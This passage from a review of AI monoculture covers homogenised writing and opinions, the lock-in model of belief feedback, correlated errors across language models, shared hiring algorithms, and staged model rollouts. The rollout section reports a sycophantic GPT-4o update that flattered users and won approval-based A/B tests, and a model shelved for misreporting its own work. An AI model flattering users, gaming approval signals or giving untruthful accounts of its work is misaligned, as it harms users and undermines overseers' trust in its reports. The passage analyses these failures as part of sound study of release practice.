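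Widespread use of AI also makes homogenization harder to measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid online participants, but excluded the answers because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

### When users' text returns to training

The evidence is least direct on whether text altered by AI returns to training. Developers train models on text from the web and on people's reactions to earlier models, so some of it very likely does. It is less clear, even in theory, whether this reduces diversity further.

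Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model each writer's style as a mixture of a personal preference r and the shared model's style q. The writer settles at (1 − λ)r + λq, where λ is the pull towards the model. If λ is the same for everyone, the difference between two writers' styles is 1 − λ times the difference between their preferences, so 70% of the difference remains when λ = 0.3. Retraining the model on the writers' text changes q and so shifts the norm to which everyone conforms. It doesn't make the writers any more alike, because q cancels out when one writer's style is subtracted from another's.

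### The lock-in model

A different model, in which people use AI to learn what is true, gives a more worrying result. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider one AI and N − 1 people who are all estimating the same unknown number, such as how well a medicine works. In every round, each of them makes a new measurement with random error. The people also tell the AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and shares the combined estimate with everyone.

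Each belief has a precision, which measures how confident the agent is. A trust matrix W records how much of another agent's precision each agent accepts. An entry of 0 means ignoring the other agent, 0.5 means counting its precision at half its stated value, and 1 means accepting it in full. The AI gives each person a trust of λ₁, each person gives the AI a trust of λ₂, and people do not talk to each other. If pₜ lists the precision that agents have gained from their own measurements by round t, and qₜ lists their total precision, then

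qₜ₊₁ = pₜ₊₁ + Wqₜ.

The problem is double counting. Suppose Maria tells the AI that a medicine seems to work. The AI includes her opinion in its answer, and she takes that answer as independent support. She becomes more confident and tells the AI so, and it passes her added confidence on to everyone, including her.

The threshold for lock-in follows from one round trip of confidence between people and the AI. If each person's confidence rises by one unit, the AI's rises by (N − 1)λ₁ units, and its next answer raises each person's confidence by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. Each round trip therefore multiplies the recycled confidence by g = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

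If g is 0.5, one unit of confidence returns as 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, adding less than one extra unit in total. New measurements keep their influence, and the group finds the right answer. If g is 1.1, the recycled confidence grows about 117-fold in 50 round trips, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round. Errors from the early rounds outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group converges on the true value if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and has zero probability of doing so if it is above 1.

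With N = 101, there are 100 people, and lock-in occurs whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1. Even if people discounted the AI's confidence by almost 90%, and the AI discounted theirs by the same amount, the group would still become certain of something false.

This result depends heavily on keeping trust fixed as the group grows. With 1.2 billion users, trust of 0.00003 on each side would be enough for lock-in, which is hard to believe. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group gets larger. If the AI instead averages people's reports, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1 whatever the number of users. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence, which some may do on subjects they know little about. But averaging would also make the AI too cautious whenever people's reports are independent.

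In the theorem, everyone keeps making new measurements, but the result depends on contrary evidence not reducing their trust in the shared answer. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that changes over time, but in real life someone who keeps finding the shared answer wrong will probably trust it less. If enough people did this for g to stay below 1, the recycled confidence would fade and new evidence would outweigh it again. Lock-in is therefore more plausible for questions on which people seldom encounter clear evidence that they are wrong, such as moral or historical judgements, although the model's assumption of a true value fits moral questions less well.

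Their simulations with language models, which leave out new evidence, had one hundred simulated people repeatedly consult an AI authority on four political and social topics. The authority's opinions came from the group itself, and in each case the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), by contrast, found that a model instructed to be neutral pulled simulated groups away from extreme views. A simulated group's final view seems to depend on the AI's instructions, and simulated changes of mind are unreliable anyway.

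### Diversity in real ChatGPT messages

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts from the messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their diversity score depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

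On moral and political subjects, users' messages to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, but their messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. When the analysis included all subjects, diversity fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity might rise because users learn to take advantage of a model's versatility. People may also have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but this does not easily explain the opposite trends on moral and political subjects.

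The researchers then tested whether the trend turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one. By their main measure, it did on all three dates with enough data. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence for the whole feedback loop. A new version can change what people ask because it behaves differently, even if its training data included no text shaped by the previous version. Other changes around the same time can also affect a before-and-after comparison. Qiu and colleagues describe their findings as early-stage. A person's questions are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. Someone who stops asking about religion may have become more certain, lost interest or found a better source.

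### Convergence of wording

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that AI threatens diversity of language, perspective and reasoning. The evidence is much stronger for language than for perspective or reasoning.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured how widely the scores varied within each month. After ChatGPT's release, the variation declined in all three collections, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The estimated share of AI-written text helped predict later declines on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news articles.

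An experiment on older texts strengthens the evidence that AI makes writing less varied. Sourati and colleagues had three models polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. Variation in the texts' complexity fell in most cases, by up to half, but rose when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts' grammar. The rewriting also made classifiers worse at inferring writers' traits, and they labelled more of the texts as the work of older people, men and Democrats.

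Evidence on whether academic writing has become less diverse is mixed. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers, and found that vocabulary had become more varied. Authors could still have become more alike, because they could all be using the same larger vocabulary. Phrases shared between papers are a more direct measure of convergence. They became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and returned to their historical level in 2026. Words typical of AI peaked around 2024 and then became less common, so some convergence in style may be temporary.

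Computer code provides some of the clearest evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many such programs set a random seed, a number that makes random calculations repeatable. Programmers can choose almost any number, but many use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

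When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of programs that set a random seed used 42, and that share was rising by 0.3 percentage points a month. The share then rose by about 1.2 points a month and reached 91.9% in May 2026. Programs whose comments looked AI-written were more likely to use 42 than other programs by the same person or in the same contest. Using 42 is usually harmless in any single program.

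The rest of the code also became more alike. Burtch removed the seeds and comments and compared the remaining symbols and names. The trend implies that, in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, mean pairwise distance fell from about 0.79 to 0.72 and effective rank fell from about 33 to 28. The same change appeared in code by people who had competed before the release, so the arrival of new contestants cannot fully explain the convergence.

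### Convergence of ideas

The same contests provide evidence that people can write more alike without solving problems in the same way. Burtch used a second embedding that reflects what code does more than how it is written. He checked this with programs that combined five methods of analysis with five ways of naming variables. The second embedding grouped the programs by method, while the measure of wording grouped them by variable names.

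With the second embedding, neither measure of diversity declined significantly. Effective rank provides strong evidence against a substantial decline, because its confidence interval includes only a very small one. The evidence from mean pairwise distance is weaker, because its interval includes a monthly decline as large as the one in wording. Contests with more AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches as measured by mean pairwise distance, but the association was about half as strong as for wording.

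Burtch argues that people converge on the choices they leave to the assistant. A contestant may tell it which algorithm to use but not how to name variables or load the data. Names and routine steps became more alike, but the use of machine-learning algorithms did not. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding a better approach than their rivals, whereas an office worker who only wants a working program may leave the approach to the assistant too. Burtch expects ideas to converge more in such settings.

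The story experiment fits this explanation, since its writers asked the model for ideas, but its measure of similarity reflects wording as well as plot. The study of newspaper debates separates arguments from wording and finds severe convergence, but only in text that models wrote alone. Together, these studies make it likely that ideas converge when people ask a model for them and accept them with little change, but they do not establish this for people's work in general.

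Researchers also disagree about whether polishing a text changes its ideas. Sourati and colleagues found that rewritten texts kept their meaning, with a similarity score above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models moved the essays' embeddings in a common direction even when told to correct only the grammar, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. One edit removed a writer's doubts about the technology. A high similarity score is weak evidence that a text's ideas are unchanged, because changing a few words can reverse an essay's conclusion, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such scores are only a modest guide to whether two answers express the same idea.

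### Convergence of opinions

An assistant can shift average opinion without bringing people's opinions closer together. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If the assistant raises each rating by one point, the ratings become 3, 6 and 9, as far apart as before. If it instead moves each rating a tenth of the way towards 9, they become 2.7, 5.4 and 8.1, and the range shrinks from 6 points to 5.4. Opinions converge only if people far from the assistant's position move further than people close to it.

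In the spoken conversations about feminism that Frantzi and colleagues studied, GPT-4o's unprompted influence was larger on people who disagreed with its default leaning, which would tend to bring opinions closer together. But each participant had only one conversation, on one topic, and most persuasion studies report the average change in opinion, not the change in how much opinions vary.

Abdulhai and colleagues provide further indirect evidence. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were nearly 70% more likely to be neutral. However, participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have relied on it most. An essay can also be more neutral than its author, and heavy users more often said the writing was not in their own voice.

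AI can make public statements more alike even if private opinions stay the same. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading 2026 machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. Those reviews scored papers about one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and importance. Reviewers who use AI may differ from others in other ways, which could also explain these differences, but the conference bases its decisions on the submitted reviews, whatever the reviewers privately think.

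No study here clearly shows that AI has caused a lasting fall in the diversity of opinion across a population. To detect one, researchers would have to ask people with and without access to an AI assistant the same questions over a long period, and compare the spread of their answers as well as the averages.

### Newer models and personalisation

Newer models may give less repetitive answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% in the older collection. Part of this difference comes from a few models that offered several metaphors. Among answers with a single metaphor, the share was 85.1%. The wording of the request also differed slightly. A list of options could still help preserve variety, as long as users do not all choose the first one.

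Asking for variety has a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues told models to write a varied set of essays, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model, and Gemini exceeded the human figure of 65.3%. But a typical model still found only about half of the arguments human writers made, and many of its new arguments matched none of theirs. Even all five models together missed about a third of the arguments that only one person made.

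Developers could add instructions meant to make answers more varied, so users would not have to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a poet known for startling images raised the effective rank of the combined answers, a measure of their variety, from 44 to 120. The most common idea also made up a smaller share of the answers. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the gain may have been in wording. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

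Personalisation could address the problem more directly by giving each user an AI that adapts to their style. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, this can preserve lasting differences between writers, whereas a single shared AI can make them more alike. The benefit depends on each AI learning from its own user, because versions that learn mostly from the whole population will resemble each other.

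Personalisation has a drawback as a remedy for lost diversity of opinion. Qiu and colleagues warn that it may replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, in which the model returns each user's existing beliefs with added confidence. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, the personalised model also influenced simulated opinions more than any other version. A population could therefore keep its variety of opinions while each person became harder to persuade with new evidence, a change that measures of diversity across users would not detect.

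## Errors that many users and institutions share

If three doctors give a patient the same mistaken diagnosis, the second and third opinions only make the patient more confident in it. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. Correlated errors are a particular risk in a monoculture, where many people or institutions rely on the same model or very similar ones.

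### What several opinions are worth

Because an accuracy score is an average over cases, it is the same whether the three landlords' mistakes fall on different tenants or on the same ones. If two models each have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, the chance that both are wrong on the same case depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. It is 1% when the errors are independent (ρ = 0), 7.9% when ρ = 0.77 and 10% when ρ = 1. Measuring ρ requires running both models on the same cases and comparing their answers one by one.

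Correlation also limits how much people gain from averaging several judgments. Suppose that n judgments have errors with the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter) and that every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For independent judgments it would be σ²/n. The n correlated judgments are therefore worth only as much as

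n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent opinions. More models of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.3 here. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the models share, which averaging does not reduce at all.

Combining forecasts from copies of the same model adds little, because the copies share many of their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of ten agents running on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, which made the group equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%).

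### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models, mostly on two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models on a fixed set of questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

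| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. As models improve, the mistakes they still make are more likely to be the same ones. Buying from different suppliers is therefore an unreliable way to get independent opinions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also makes this point. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

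Shared errors also weaken behavioural tests that use a language model as the grader. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the grader were marked as correct.

The chance figures in the table are probably too low, because some questions are harder than others and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Suppose that two models err independently on any given question, and each fails on 2% of easy questions and 38% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model's overall error rate is 20%, and both fail on 7.2% of questions because their errors concentrate on the hard half. A chance figure calculated only from the overall error rates would be 4%.

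In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-analysed data from both leaderboards using a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Much of the apparent excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative.

But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model fails on a question because all of them learned the same falsehood, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated. The similarity appeared only when they added models from other companies, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models had all missed. They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether its models form a monoculture. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and their remaining similarities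 follow the models' origins, which is better evidence of a real monoculture.

When every model misjudges the same person, the cause makes no difference to that person, but the remedy depends on it. A different model can correct an error caused by a flaw the others share, though it may do no better if the case is hard for all models.

### From models' errors to people's decisions

Correlated models lead to correlated decisions only if people follow them, but even a little reliance can matter. Suppose that 100 people estimate a quantity, with independent errors of variance σ². Each then combines their own estimate, weighted 80%, with the same model's estimate, weighted 20%. If the model is about as accurate as each person, everyone becomes more accurate, because the variance of each person's error falls to about (0.8² + 0.2²)σ² = 0.68σ². But the variance of their average rises from 0.01σ² to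 about 0.046σ², because all 100 estimates now share the model's error and averaging doesn't cancel it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for both kinds of correlation in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, answered 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, the figure used above. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people's forecasts equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent opinions.

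The correlation of 0.77 overstates how far the models share a flaw. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two perfect forecasters both gave an event its true probability of 70%, their errors would be identical whatever happened. Some of the correlation therefore comes from chance in the events themselves. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is harder to explain by chance.

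To find out whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but also towards what eventually happened. After accounting for this, Spiro estimated that for every 10 points between the models' forecast and the human one, people moved an extra 0.23 points towards the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.27 to 0.73, so the study did not detect that people had absorbed the models' errors.

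This is weak evidence that no transfer occurred. The study had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of the estimated size about three times in four. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded from February 2023, when people had had little time to adopt ChatGPT. It used later models to represent the AI's opinion. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to defer to them. Less expert users may behave differently, like the medical students who kept repeating an AI's diagnostic error after its advice had stopped.

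People also influence models. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters already overestimated the chance of "yes" most on roughly the same topics as the models later did. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, but if Spiro is right, a person who checks a hunch with a model may get an answer containing the same error that led to the hunch.

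### When every firm adopts the better algorithm

A shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions overall even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm, which would give both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

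Sharing a ranking hurts the firm that chooses second. It has to settle for the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own recruiters might have had a different favourite who was still available. Under the conditions of the proof, an independent first choice of this kind is better on average than a shared second choice. The argument then takes three steps:

1. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it does better to keep its own recruiters.
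2. Now make the algorithm more accurate, until that firm gains equally from either option. Joining its rival brings it the same result as relying on recruiters against a rival with the algorithm.
3. The firm would do better still if its rival used recruiters too, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm.

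If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm will prefer it whatever the other does. Both then adopt it, and on average they hire worse people than if both had used their recruiters.

The loss in the quality of hires is limited. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a later proof that when firms choose freely among ranking methods, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. These results concern the quality of the people hired, not what happens to applicants whom the algorithm misjudges.

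### One vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence on applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It covers 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics.

The algorithms were classifiers, not language models, and assessed how applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained one to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. On average, the classifiers recommended 58% of the applications for a position. The researchers treat the rest as rejections, because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications and a recruiter was unlikely to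 look at any that weren't recommended.

Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance alone, so Bommasani and colleagues compared the results with a baseline, the rate expected if the decisions were independent. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied for. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 60% of their applicants, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

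The observed rate of rejection by all positions was above this baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% (about 3,600 people) were rejected by all of them. Among those who applied to exactly ten, the rate was 4%, but this group was small, with about 21 of 522 people rejected by all ten.

Applying more widely would have helped. The researchers had pymetrics run its models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person had recommendations from at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job. When the simulation drew only on positions that had attracted overlapping groups of applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

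One likely reason is that different classifiers scored the same record. Pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for any new application in that time. In a few cases different employers used the same classifier, though hardly anyone applied to two of those employers.

The study does not establish which rejections were mistaken, because it included no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. This also makes the excess over the baseline harder to interpret. The baseline treats applicants for a position as interchangeable. If some people were less suitable for most of these jobs, good screening methods would tend to reject the same people even if the methods were entirely separate.

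Bommasani and colleagues support their baseline with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections by all employers were about as common as independent decisions would predict. But those researchers had made the CVs about equally appealing, which removed the differences in suitability that might explain the excess of such rejections among real applicants. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the excess came from having a single vendor.

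The data also show how an overall average can hide harm to a group. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% from White people. The ratio is 0.90, and US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as possible discrimination. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to those positions.

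### Fixed vacancies

Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not leave more people without jobs. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, though the choice may affect which ten. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because each firm that loses its first choice moves down the list. The opposite conclusion depends on assuming that every firm hires everyone above a fixed score, which would mean that using independent algorithms creates extra jobs.

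Kim and colleagues simulated hiring under two sets of assumptions. In the first simulation, 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% had none, although some of them may have been poor candidates. In the second simulation, 30 firms had one job each and 60 people applied, so half went unhired under any system. The people hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose.

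The reply is convincing about how many people are hired in a single round, but less reassuring about the same people missing out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings will change, but that depends on the product. With pymetrics, one poor set of game results could count against someone for most of a year.

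### Credit, medicine and security

In some other markets, too, one person's rejection benefits another. If three landlords wrongly refuse the same applicant, each lets their flat to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to university places and, as a first approximation, to credit, since lenders have a fixed amount of money to lend.

Rejecting one applicant is less likely to benefit another in lending than in hiring. A bank that refuses a borrower may lend the money to someone else, but it may also buy government bonds or give a larger loan to an existing customer. If every bank refuses anyone whose estimated default risk exceeds a fixed limit, shared overestimates of risk increase the number of people without credit. Banks with similar models may also all tighten lending at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote legal scholars who say that methods of credit assessment converged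 and then failed together when economic conditions changed.

Hedden and Raghavan leave medical advice to future work. It has no fixed number of vacancies, so when a model misses a patient's illness, nobody else receives a correct diagnosis in exchange. If each patient consults only one doctor, sharing a model need not raise the expected number of mistakes, but it makes them happen together. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each see one patient with the same rare disease. If their tools fail independently 5% of the time, about 50 patients will be misdiagnosed. If all the clinics use one tool that has a 5% chance of not recognising the disease, there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 patients will be misdiagnosed. A second opinion from another clinic would not help, because its copy of the tool would miss the disease too.

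Shared errors are worse when they are security flaws, because attackers look for the flaws that most systems share. Suppose that 1,000 companies each have one flaw in their software. If there are ten different flaws, each in 100 companies, an attacker who discovers one can break into 100 companies. If a popular coding assistant has written the same flaw into all 1,000 programs, an attacker who discovers it can break into all 1,000 companies, even though the average number of flaws per program is still one.

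Shared errors may also last longer. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options, each person taking whichever had worked better so far. If the better option had an unlucky start, people who pooled all their information could abandon it and never learn that it was better. With several separate groups, at least one usually kept trying the better option, which made its discovery more likely. In practice, large platforms do some deliberate experimenting, and users who ignore recommendations also generate new evidence.

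### Keeping errors apart

Equally accurate models can often give different answers, which researchers call model multiplicity. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt, and found some monoculture and some multiplicity. The models were similar, but it was rare for a person to have no chance with any of them. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model.

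Institutions could also average the outputs of several algorithms and all use the result. In simulated hiring by Hedden and Raghavan, this worked slightly better than giving each firm its own algorithm, and both worked better than having every firm share a single ordinary algorithm. But the simulation assumed that the algorithms' errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of algorithms would reduce error no more than averaging 1.3 independent ones. Combining real firms' judgments would also require collecting them first, which could cost more than the algorithm saves.

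A more direct approach is to train models so that they rarely all fail on the same case. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how far this is possible for programs that sort cases into two classes. If a training method produces a model that fails on a particular person with probability q, then k models trained on separate samples will all fail on that person with probability qᵏ. For q = 20% and three models, this is 0.8%. But each model needs its own sample, and models trained on small samples are less accurate.

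A developer can sometimes use one data sample to train several models that rarely all fail the same person. This works when the person's result depends mainly on random choices made in training, such as the starting values of a model's parameters, and each model is trained with different choices. Cohen and colleagues proved that it works for replicable methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples if the random choices stay the same. Such a model depends little on which sample the developer happened to draw, so most of the variation comes from the random choices. The proof covers simple classifiers, and the paper does not establish that the results carry over to large language models.

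Developers cannot rely on these methods to protect people who are missing from the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career history. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no such applicants, and every model trained on a sample without them may then reject them all. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and about 0.1% with 7,000. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, some increase of this kind in the data needed is unavoidable when the number of models is below a limit set by the accuracy required of each. If each model may be wrong on 1% of cases, that limit is 50.

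## What a staged rollout can and cannot detect

All four harms depend on how people respond to a model, so some of the evidence can come only from people using it. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the model to larger and larger groups of users and decides at each stage whether to continue, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

### The stages of a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks an update to ChatGPT, and Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how the professional network LinkedIn widens the release of a new feature. Together they give a fairly typical sequence:

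1. Staff use the model. At OpenAI, experienced employees talk to it at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks", while others run fixed tests of ability and safety. A failed safety test can block the release.
2. Invited testers try it and report what they dislike. OpenAI had no regular stage of this kind in early 2025, but has since planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases. Serious complaints could stop the release, although people who volunteer for early access may not be typical users.
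3. A small share of users, chosen at random, get the new model while the rest keep the old one. Developers call this an A/B test. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Worse results than the old model's would count against the release.
4. The developer widens the release. LinkedIn advises its teams to raise the share to 50% and stay there for at least a week, then move to 100%, sometimes pausing for a day to check that its computers can cope. An unexpected drop in any important measure can halt the process.
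5. The developer keeps watching after everyone has the new version, and restores the old one if something is wrong. This is a rollback.

A full staged rollout can be quick. At LinkedIn, the average experiment took four steps of about six days each. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from 13 organisations that most experiments last two weeks or less.

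LinkedIn expands a rollout to 50% of users because an even split gives the most precise comparison. If a share q of users has the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)]. At 5%, the confidence interval is about 2.3 times as wide as at 50%.

For a service the size of ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, a rollout to just 1 per cent reaches 12 million people. Comparing them with a control group of the same size could detect an average difference of about 0.001 standard deviations, far smaller than any trial with volunteers could find.

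A staged rollout can detect a difference only in what the company records. The company's logs include ratings and hours of use but not loneliness, and most users would ignore a survey. Some of the recorded measures could also be misleading. A user who becomes dependent on an assistant will open it more often, and a developer who treats more frequent use as a good sign would count that as an improvement.

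### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's checks in April 2025, but the company withdrew it within days. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

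The fixed tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good test results, and it released the model based on the results.

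OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, to limit the problem, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

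The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because users' approval was a factor both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its replies are good for people.

OpenAI could have tested for flattery by showing the model a bad business plan or a one-sided account of a quarrel and grading how readily it agreed. The company has since added such tests to its release process. It also promised to let faults such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when the A/B results look good. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model gave untruthful accounts of its own work.

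No test in the weeks before 24 April could have measured what months of flattery do to someone's beliefs or friendships, and the rollout did not measure it either. Users had the update for about five days at most before the rollback, which was too short for a slow effect to develop. The rollback therefore protected users from that effect but left no evidence of how large it would have been.

The rollback also depended on the fault being obvious. A slightly less flattering model might have drawn few complaints and stayed in use for months.

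### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah sets in advance the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering adults in the state prescriptions for mild to moderate acne without a doctor's visit. Its app scores photographs of the patient's face, checks their medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

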